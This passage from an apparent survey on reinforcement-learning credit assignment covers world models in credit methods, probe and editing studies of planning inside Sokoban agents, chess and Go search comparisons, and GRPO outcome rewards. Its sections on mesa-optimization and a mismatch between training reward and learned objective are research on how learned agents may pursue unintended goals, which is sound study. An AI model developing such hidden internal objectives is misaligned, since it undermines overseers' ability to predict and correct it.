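In a 100-step task where only the first action affected the final reward and every reward was noisy, the Shapley agent succeeded in all runs, compared with about 58% for the simple policy gradient and about 5% for PPO. In another task, one early choice led to a game of skill and the other to a coin flip. Several older credit methods matched or beat the Shapley agent there without noise, but it beat all of them when noise was added. A third task required up to 25 correct actions in a row, with a smaller immediate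 reward available as an alternative each time. Every agent started with one successful episode in its memory, but only the Shapley agent, helped by a replay scheme that favoured important actions, succeeded beyond ten steps. It made 16 simulated replays for each real episode, so it used fewer real episodes but more simulation.

All these tasks were small, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. It also plans directly during training, by trying alternative actions and evaluating their consequences. The trained policy acts without these replays, so the search happens only during training.

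### Two worlds and what the credit reveals

The Shapley method uses the simulator as its world model. The other methods have to learn what they need to know about the world, and the amount varies a great deal. For example, suppose an agent can press a left or a right button. In World 1 the left button leads to a red room and the right button to a blue room, and in World 2 the rooms are swapped. Each room has a box, and opening it gives 10 points while ignoring it gives 0. The agent presses each button half the time, and in either room it opens the box half the time.

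In both worlds, the Q-value is 5 for pressing either button, 10 for opening a box and 0 for ignoring it. An exact credit model may or may not have to distinguish between the two worlds.

| Credit model | What it learns to predict | Must it know which button leads where? |
|---|---|---|
| Return predictor (RUDDER) | The return, from the episode so far | No |
| Hindsight model using a later state | The action, from the state before it and a later state | Yes |
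| Hindsight model using a later reward (COCOA) | The action, from the state before it and a later reward | No |
| Backward model | The previous state and action | Yes |
| Reconstructive memory (TVT) | The present image, last action and reward, from a stored code | No, but each episode's stored codes record it |

A return predictor needs only the features that affect the return under the current policy. The state-based hindsight model is an inverse of the dynamics, so it captures more about the environment. By Bayes' rule, its ratio for a later state is proportional to the chance of reaching that state after each action. An agent could therefore pursue any state as a goal by picking the action with the highest ratio, which gives the best chance of reaching the goal if the agent then follows its usual policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the model only for credit. They expect it to be easier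 to learn than a forward model because it predicts one of a few actions and doesn't have to generate a future state.

Most of that knowledge makes credit assignment worse. Meulemans and colleagues show that variance is lowest with the encoding that reveals least about earlier actions. That encoding is the bare reward, and it gives a model that cannot distinguish the two worlds. The counterfactual method of Mesnard and colleagues similarly avoids modelling the environment by discarding the parts of the episode that would require a model.

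Meulemans and colleagues see one practical reason to use a forward model instead of an inverse model. An inverse model depends on the policy, so the agent must keep relearning it from recent experience. A forward model remains valid when the policy changes, and the agent can learn it from old data, so they propose estimating the coefficients from episodes simulated with it. Credit assignment would then depend on a full world model again.

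According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), C3, a credit method for language models, replaces one turn of a conversation with a default turn and typically has a language model estimate how the rest would have gone, without rerunning the conversation. In the survey's account, the resulting score depends on the model making the estimate, so it can differ from the turn's actual effect.

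### Is a return predictor an implicit world model?

The case for this is strongest in rich tasks. To predict returns correctly at every step, a network has to distinguish any two histories with different expected returns, even if the rewards differ only much later. If RUDDER's predictor raises its estimate when the agent takes the key, it has in some form learned that keys lead to opened doors. A network that correctly predicted the chance of winning from every chess position would have learned much of what a search would find.

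The argument becomes a proof if the network has to predict returns for many different reward functions. For each reward function $i$, the Q-values satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s')$$

If someone knows the rewards and values, the only unknowns are the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Each reward function adds one equation, and enough sufficiently different reward functions determine the probabilities uniquely. For example, if only the red room's box gives points, pressing the left button is worth 5 in World 1 and 0 in World 2, so an accurate predictor for that task must distinguish the two worlds. Theorems about policies that can pursue many goals use a similar idea.

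But the argument fails for RUDDER's predictor, because it learns from only one reward function. If both boxes are worth 10, one network could predict returns perfectly in both worlds and give every action the same credit. It would not represent where either button leads, so it could not help an agent avoid the red room if that room caught fire. Accurate return prediction on a single task therefore does not require a world model.

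A network may still learn more than its task requires. To test this, one can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. In the button example, the probe would predict the colour of the next room before the agent entered it. If the probe succeeded only after the network was trained on returns, and changing the activations it used also changed the predicted return, that would be good evidence that the network used a model of the transitions.

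Inspecting the credit a model assigns is a weaker test of what it knows about the world. Meulemans and colleagues plotted their learned coefficients in a task with several interleaved choices and found that actions in one context received credit only for rewards in the same context. The model had therefore learned which choices earn which rewards, but a model could learn that without being able to predict the rooms in between.

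### What remains after training

An agent needs its credit model only while it is learning. Alipov and colleagues trained the hindsight classifier as a separate network. The classifier uses the policy's probabilities, but the policy does not need the classifier to choose an action, so a developer can delete it when training ends. A developer can also delete RUDDER's predictor. After that, what such a network learned about the world remains only to the extent that it shaped the policy.

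Mesnard and colleagues' agent is different because its parts share weights. The loss that trains the hindsight baseline also changes the recurrent network from which the policy computes its actions. If a developer deleted the baseline, the network that computes $\Phi_t$ and the action classifier after training, the policy would keep the features that this loss created. Mesnard and colleagues cite earlier work by Arthur Guez and others, in which learning to predict returns from summaries of the future improved agents' internal representations even though the policy update was ordinary.

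The effect of sharing weights between the policy and the credit model depends on what the credit model has to predict. Sharing weights with a return predictor encourages the policy's layers to represent what affects reward, as already happens in ordinary actor-critic agents whose policy and value function share layers. Sharing them with a state-based hindsight model would encourage those layers to represent which actions lead to which states, which is closer to what planning requires. A developer who wants good credit assignment without leaving a world model in the policy would do better with a separate network, or with a shared one that predicts only rewards.

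Deleting the credit model is only a partial safeguard. An agent that continues to learn after deployment still needs the model. TVT's memory cannot be removed, because the agent reads it to act. A policy can also learn how the world works without the credit model, because this helps it choose well, so showing that a deployed agent has no world model would require examining the policy itself.

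## Planning found inside agents trained without a model

A policy may contain a world model or a search procedure even after the developer has deleted the credit model. Some of the most detailed studies of policies have used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes around a small warehouse. The networks in these studies had no built-in planner or separate world model, and they learned from reward with conventional credit assignment.

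### The game and the credit signal

In Sokoban, the agent moves around a grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 generated levels and tested them on new ones, so memorizing solutions to the training levels would not have helped.

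The deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is an LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board, with a separate list of numbers for each square. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and information passes between neighbouring squares in every tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Guez and colleagues trained it using a policy gradient method with a learned value function as its baseline and a discount factor of 0.97. They computed λ-returns with λ = 0.97 over stretches of 20 steps, using the agent's own value estimate in place of the rewards after each stretch. They used V-trace to correct for slightly older versions of the policy having collected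 some of the experience.

The agent had intermediate rewards, and its training bootstrapped credit over many steps. Within a stretch, a TD error 19 steps after a move still contributes about 31% of its size to that move's credit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median training level takes 30 steps to solve. The finishing bonus therefore usually falls outside the stretch that contains the first move, and affects that move only through the value estimates.

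### Evidence from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels. A ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%, and an agent built to imagine moves with a learned model solved 84%. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, but its score fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. After training on 10,000 levels, it scored 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

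To test whether extra time to compute helps, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory does not follow the layout of the board, did not improve.

This evidence is all behavioural, and a network without plans might behave the same way. For example, a network that judged each push by the pattern of nearby walls and boxes could also need several steps to combine information from across the board. Stronger evidence would come from finding a plan in the network's activations and showing that changing it changes what the agent does.

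### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for this mechanistic evidence by checking whether the agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, which is how they define planning. They trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps, with the same discount, λ and 20-step stretches, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares helped little. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

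The network doesn't appear to store its plan as a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, they did only slightly better than probes given only the board.

The arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, on several paths at once. In one hand-made level, the first arrows led a box through a corridor to the nearest target. That route would have failed because the box would have blocked the agent's way through. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. Examples like this are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the rest of the evidence because they are selected individual cases.

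To measure how plans improve with time, Bush and colleagues also kept the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better over these ticks, as one would expect if the network gradually refined its plan.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan guides behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited it. A linear probe has one vector for each possible answer, and adding an answer's vector to a square's activations writes that answer into the network. They built 400 levels with a short route and a long route. In 200 of them the agent could walk either route, and in the other 200 it could push a box along either route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and the appropriate direction onto the start of the long one, and counted a success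 if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Success rate of the edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Walking route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

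The random vectors' results varied widely, but their success rate was often about 30%, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The trained vectors did much better at every layer. After an edit, the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the plan.

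Bush and colleagues then examined the network every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes read the plan, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had five steps to think. This links the plans to the behavioural evidence, but only as a correlation, since many abilities improve together early in training.

### Agents with fewer ticks or no memory

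The repeated ticks could be seen as a planner partly built in by the designers, so Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1) agent, which has nine layers and runs through them only once per move. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and an additional 5.3% of medium levels when given five steps to think. Probes could read the box plan in layers 6 to 8, and editing the plan changed the agent's route. A DRC(1,9) agent, with one layer and nine ticks, also formed plans, but it solved only 84.9% of levels and gained 0.8% from thinking time.

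They also tested a ResNet with 24 blocks. The plan for the boxes became easier to read up to about the tenth block, and the plan for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. In two of the four levels they show, the network had a workable plan by the tenth block. The ResNet seems to do in successive layers what the DRC does in successive ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar plan in their own ResNet, but it did not improve from one move to the next, because the network computes everything afresh at each move. A plan can form without repeated ticks and memory, though both help a network to plan.

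Bush and colleagues call the ResNet results preliminary. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, because the layout of a DRC's memory suits games played on a grid.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) agent for two billion steps and studied it mostly on harder levels. Their probe for box movements predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Using the probe, they changed the direction of a push 49% of the time, or 82% counting any new direction that did not obviously make the level unsolvable.

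They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle and came back to where it had started without touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points with each step. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the decoded plan improved about 60% faster during them than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they trained new agents that lost fewer points for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced much of the circling with standing still. Training had favoured extra computation even though the extra steps lost points.

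The extra time to think mainly prevents early mistakes. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon on the levels that it needed the extra time to solve.

### How the network builds a plan

Probes show that a plan exists, but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process through the weights of the same network. The network's 96 channels each hold one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Repeatedly wiping the memory of these 59 channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

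The network builds a plan in four overlapping stages:

1. The input layers place activation next to boxes and targets, which starts short pieces of path.
2. Learned weights copy activation from each square to the next one in the channel's direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights turn corners, so a path goes straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same copying weights carry it back along the path and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over.
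4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

The copying weights amount to part of a transition model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The same weights operate on every square, so the procedure isn't tied to one board size. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

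On this evidence, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The case is good but incomplete. The network builds rival paths, discards those that hit obstacles and acts on the ones that remain. But in 2024, many of the same researchers had concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value, because they found no record of each plan's value. The later paper treats the strength of activation along a path as a rough value. However, the network compares these values square by square, and it doesn't seem to score a whole plan against an explicit objective.

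The paper also found a small mismatch between the training reward and what the network computes. Training penalised every step, but the activations do not record path length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path is the first to join a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it is an example of the kind Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

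### Foraging without a map

Evidence from less regular environments is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents with PPO in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid with food, water and predators. An agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it and earns reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

Trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops and later went straight back to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had been recently, eaten less and met fewer predators. A simple decoder could also read an agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour that emerged without a world model.

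Two things weaken that interpretation. The agents were also trained to predict their own position, and without that objective the decoder did no better than chance, so learning from reward alone had not produced the readable position code. The researchers also did not change the code to see whether the agent went somewhere else. An agent with regular habits has a predictable future position, so the decoding doesn't show that the agent compares possible routes. The results do show that memory guides its choices, and agents without a recurrent network did much worse.

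### What competence requires

The studies so far examined particular networks. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem based on an agent's performance instead. If an agent's chance of success is close to the best possible for every goal in a large family of multi-step goals, its choices alone determine the environment's transition probabilities, up to an error that shrinks as the goals get longer.

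The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Take the earlier example of the two buttons, but let the left button lead to the red room with an unknown probability $p$. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways:

- press the left button first, and then reach the red room at most $k$ times in ten further presses of the left button;
- press the right button first, and then reach the red room more than $k$ times in ten further presses of the left button.

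The agent's first press shows which option it has chosen. If $p = 0.7$, the chance of more than six visits to the red room is 65%, so a capable agent presses right when $k = 6$. The chance of at most seven visits is 62%, so it presses left when $k = 7$. The switch at $k = 7$ gives an estimate of 7/10 for $p$. With a hundred presses, the switch would give $p$ to within about 0.01. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly near the switch, where the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, but a wrong choice far from it would lower its chance of success too much.

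This argument depends on long goals. An agent that only has to reach the red room on its next step just needs to know which button is more likely to lead there. It would press the same button whether the odds were 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent with only one-step goals need not reveal any transition probability.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can reach any state from any other, that it sees the whole state, and that it does not randomise its actions. A 2026 extension removes the last two assumptions. An agent that randomises still needs the information, because flipping a coin between options with a 65% and a 35% chance of success would succeed only 50% of the time, instead of 65%.

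The theorem doesn't cover the DRC agents, because a push into a corner in Sokoban can't be undone and the agents learned only one kind of goal. The partial transition model in their weights is therefore an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the theorem.

Even where the theorem applies, an agent can have a world model in this sense without searching with it. In the button example, a table could store the right first press for each value of $k$ from 0 to 9. The table is enough to work out that $p$ is about 0.7, but an agent using it would only look up one entry, without comparing sequences of actions. A table for a large family of goals would be enormous, so training may favor something more compact, but the proof doesn't show that this must be a search procedure.

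### What these agents can't show about credit

The Sokoban agents learned with bootstrapped multi-step credit and also developed a form of internal search, so the two can occur together. Each network also learned a value function, but this did not make planning at decision time redundant.

None of the studies varied only the credit method. The closest comparison is between two studies that weren't designed to be compared. Bush and colleagues used λ = 0.97, which spreads credit over about 17 steps, while Taufeeque and colleagues used λ = 0.5, which spreads it over about two. Both networks formed plans. But Taufeeque and colleagues also used a step penalty ten times as large, trained for eight times as long and showed the agent images instead of a symbolic board, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of λ.

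More accurate credit assignment could lead a network to search less or more. If the network learned sooner which early push had ruined a level, it might store better rules of thumb and need less search. But training also has to find the search procedure, and more accurate credit could help it do so. Either way, the levels would still vary, which favours internal search in Hubinger and colleagues' formula.

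Besides the credit method, an agent's architecture and length of training also affect whether it benefits from time to think. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary LSTM learned from the same kind of credit as the DRC agents but gained nothing from time to think. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, the benefit appeared mostly within the first 70 million training steps. It then held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones after about 200 million steps. They speculate that the network had learned better rules for when to think. If so, more training with the same credit replaced some of the deliberation on medium levels but not on the hardest ones.

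## Learned credit and search on problems not seen before

The Sokoban agents learned to search in a game where every test level was new. This fits a common argument for expecting search, that credit assignment improves behaviour only in situations that resemble past experience, while search can work out an answer to a new one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network that searches can fit its actions to a new situation immediately, whereas training can only correct the network afterwards. They compare plants, whose responses evolution must tune in advance, with animals, whose brains can work out a response to something new.

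The argument has three premises:

1. Credit assignment works by changing stored values or weights after an outcome, so it cannot respond to a situation the agent is meeting for the first time.
2. What the agent stored in past situations is a poor guide to new ones.
3. Search can find a good action in a new situation without any experience of it.

The claim about timing is true by definition. The other two are matters of degree, and they depend on what exactly is new.

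### Three versions of the same maze

Suppose an agent in a maze of 100 squares earns 10 points by fetching a key and carrying it to a door. Its state is the square it stands on plus whether it has the key, so there are 200 states.

| What has changed | Stored values | Policy network that generalizes | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right | Right, but slower |
| The layout of the maze | Wrong or missing | Often right | Right, if the model covers walls, keys and doors |
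| The rule: the door now needs two keys joined together | Wrong | Wrong, unless training varied such rules | Wrong until the model includes the new rule |

If the maze never changes, 800 stored numbers, one for each of four moves in each state, settle every choice.

Suppose a wall may or may not stand in each of 20 places, which makes about a million mazes. Values stored by square were learned in the old maze, so they may send the agent into a wall in a new one. A separate table for every maze would need more than 800 million entries, nearly all of them for mazes the agent never trained in. A network that receives a picture of the maze can learn features that matter in all of them, such as whether a corridor leads towards the key. It will go wrong where these features are misleading, for instance at a long dead end that starts in the right direction. A search with an accurate model can find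 the shortest route in any of the mazes by examining at most 200 states.

Under the new rule, search no longer has an automatic advantage. A planner with the old model predicts that one key will open the door, so it makes the same mistake as an agent with the old values. Once a sign or a failed attempt has corrected the model, the planner has 500 states to consider, because the agent may hold neither key, either one, both loose or both joined. It can find the whole plan before earning the new reward. A value learner must first join the keys by chance and then pass the door's reward back along the new route.

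Whether a rule counts as new depends on how varied the training was. If training had varied what doors require and shown the agent each requirement, a door that needs two joined keys would be a familiar kind of problem.

A change of goal within a familiar maze is easier to analyse. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which contains the theorem about the two buttons, also gives a bound for agents that often fail. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, on goals with up to a hundred parts, must still encode every transition probability to within about 0.1. But the theorem doesn't cover the two joined keys, because they change the environment's rules.

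### Chess without search

Chess is like the maze with a changing layout. The rules stay the same, but almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. It scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking at later positions. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. Stored knowledge can therefore be a good guide to new situations.

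However, the network's knowledge came from search. Ruoss and colleagues labelled their data with Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion pairs of position and move, or about 8,864 days of computation in total. The network is an example of amortization, and it doesn't show how far learning from game results alone would get.

The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. The labels gave every forced mate a value of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five, and the network could switch between winning plans until the game ended in a draw. A player that worked out a line of moves could follow it. But discounting the value by 1% per move would have ranked the quicker mate higher, so the labels partly caused the failure.

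A network that generalizes this well might do so by searching internally. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a DQN agent good at chess would have to learn something like a tree search, given realistic limits on computation. Ruoss and colleagues tested whether adding layers, which could allow more steps of search, helped when the number of parameters was fixed. Puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with two layers to about 80% with eight, and changed little from there to 32. Deeper networks are better at many tasks, so this is weak evidence of search.

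Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. They approximated each layer with simpler parts that are easier to interpret, then switched parts off to see which moves became less likely. The network's top two moves in a position depended on largely separate parts, with an average overlap of 7%, as if it assessed the moves in parallel. In one example, they also found a form of lookahead that earlier work had reported.

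Another example looks much less like search. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and preferred a different one at 36%. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn from a square that had nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 92%. A search one move deep would have found the mate with or without the pawn. Across puzzles, the network's accuracy fell as the mate got further away:

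| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without search | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

Longer puzzles may also give the network more chances to make a mistake, so the decline doesn't measure how far it looks ahead. The Sokoban agents are still the clearer example of a network that handles new problems by learning to search.

### The same network with and without search

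A more direct test is to have the same trained network play with and without search. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. A tree search chose the moves in those games, and DeepMind trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner. Credit for the value estimates therefore came from the final result, and credit for individual moves came from the search.

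On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the finished network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move. Five seconds of search per move raised its score by more than 2,000 points, to 5,185. If the scale is accurate over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Training had still made the network alone almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which scored 3,144 with search and 176 graphics processors.

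Ruoss and colleagues made the same comparison for two chess programs, Leela Chess Zero and DeepMind's AlphaZero. The ratings come from their own tournament, so they are not comparable with the Go ratings or with the Lichess rating of 2895.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

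Leela's value network alone was almost as strong as AlphaZero with search, and adding search gained it 440 points. The transformer scored 2299 in this tournament. It was 171 points weaker than AlphaZero with search over whole games, but the difference looks smaller on puzzles, where it solved almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). *Stop Regressing* (2024) also reports that a better training loss closed the gap to AlphaZero with search, but it measured this on puzzles. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list for computer programs in April 2026.

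Outside board games, search at decision time has mattered less. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model instead of receiving the rules. They switched off parts of its search in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. On a scale from a random policy (0%) to the full agent (100%), the median scores were:

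| Where the agent used deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both, but not after training | 90.3% |
| For both, and after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Hamrick and colleagues had expected this, partly because a search compares several actions from the same state and so assigns credit more finely. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. These tests used the tasks the agents had trained on, so they provide little evidence about problems not seen before.

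### Does search help more when the problem is new?

Search could add strength because a network's estimates are imprecise, even for familiar positions. If the novelty argument is right, search should also help more on problems that are less like the training data.

Hamrick and colleagues tested this with a simplified Pac-Man game, training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then having them play new ones. Search with a perfect simulator helped most after training on few mazes, as the argument predicts, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes. Search with the learned model helped only slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and scores fell sharply beyond that.

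In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed from their training data every position that only a pawn promotion can produce, such as one with three white queens. They then trained a network the same size as the 2024 network to copy Stockfish's moves. On puzzles containing such positions, the network chose Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles.

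They then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, all of which search. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time in Horde, so it had learned how pieces move better than it had learned to pursue a different aim. These results fit the novelty argument, but the network learned by imitation, so they test how well a policy generalizes, not how well credit assignment works.

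On Lichess, where the network also played humans, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human players also depend on memorised openings, so the shuffled starting position hurts both sides. If so, an agent that relies on stored knowledge loses ground on new problems mainly to opponents that search.

Horde also shows that search needs a model of the game's rules. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because its goal is to checkmate the opposing king, and White has no king. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version whose programmers had added the rules of chess variants. Similarly, the planner in the maze with two keys could handle the new rule only after its model included it.

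### What search needs from learned values

Few planners can search all the way to the reward. Chess offers about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so ten moves, five by each player, already give about 600 trillion sequences. A planner therefore stops after some number of steps $d$ and uses a learned value for the state it has reached:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+d-1}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^d V(s_{t+d})\Big]$$

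In the key-and-door task, a planner that looks 20 steps ahead from step 1 finds only apples, whether or not it takes the key. Its estimates for the two choices differ only if the stored value at step 21 is already 10 points higher with the key. Credit assignment must therefore have carried the door's reward back 80 steps, from step 101 to step 21, before the search can help. Each extra step of search shortens that distance by one.

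Errors in a learned model accumulate as a search goes deeper. If the model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, a predicted path is entirely right 82% of the time after 20 steps and 37% after 100. The deeper the search, the more it relies on the model rather than on learned values. The tree search that RUDDER beat failed because it lacked learned values.

A perfect model does not make up for inaccurate value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search, which concentrates on moves to which the policy gives high probability, with a search that tried every move equally. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the true simulator. In Sokoban, trying all five actions and taking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy without any search. The agent had rarely taken the bad actions in training, so its value estimates for them were unreliable,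 and the search could choose a bad action because its value was overestimated.

Learned values can evaluate some positions that search can't. In chess, a fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely, so looking further ahead never reveals a result. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network without search finding the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluating the position as a draw.

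In MuZero, search produces better training targets, and the improved values and policy then guide later searches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later versions for environments with randomness and for more complex sets of actions. But MuZero learns its model and its values from the same experience, so a new rule such as the two joined keys would make both wrong.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search in difficult environments is "ineffective without a strong value function or policy to guide it". They add that it is unclear whether an agent needs a model at all if its values and policy generalize to a new problem. The chess and Go results suggest that the agent can still benefit from one, because the networks' estimates were accurate enough on new positions to guide a search but not to replace it.

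## Outcome-only rewards and search in chains of thought

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, often for thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In this chain of thought it may try an approach, spot a mistake and go back to try another, so it can search in readable text without anyone supplying a planner. Developers usually train it with an outcome-only reward, which depends on whether the final answer is right. Each token is an action, so training has to assign credit to the steps of the search as well as to the answer.

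### The same credit for every token

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method that has since become standard. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained only to predict text, without first training it on worked solutions. At each training step, the model answered 32 questions, 16 times each. For maths questions, a program gave each answer 1 if its result matched the known one and 0 if it did not, plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags.

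The learning rule, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has no value function. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ answers, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO then changes the probability of every token in the answer in proportion to that one number:

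$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$. The full rule also limits how much the probabilities can change in one update and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model.

Countdown, a number puzzle, makes a small example. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used it to study how reasoning develops. Suppose a model must combine 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number once, to make 32, and writes four answers:

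| Answer | Reward | Credit for each token |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out 30. Wait, 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32. | 1 | +1.73 |
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. | 0 | −0.58 |
| 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 + 4 = 12. | 0 | −0.58 |
| 30 + 25 = 55, 55 − 3 − 4 = 48. | 0 | −0.58 |

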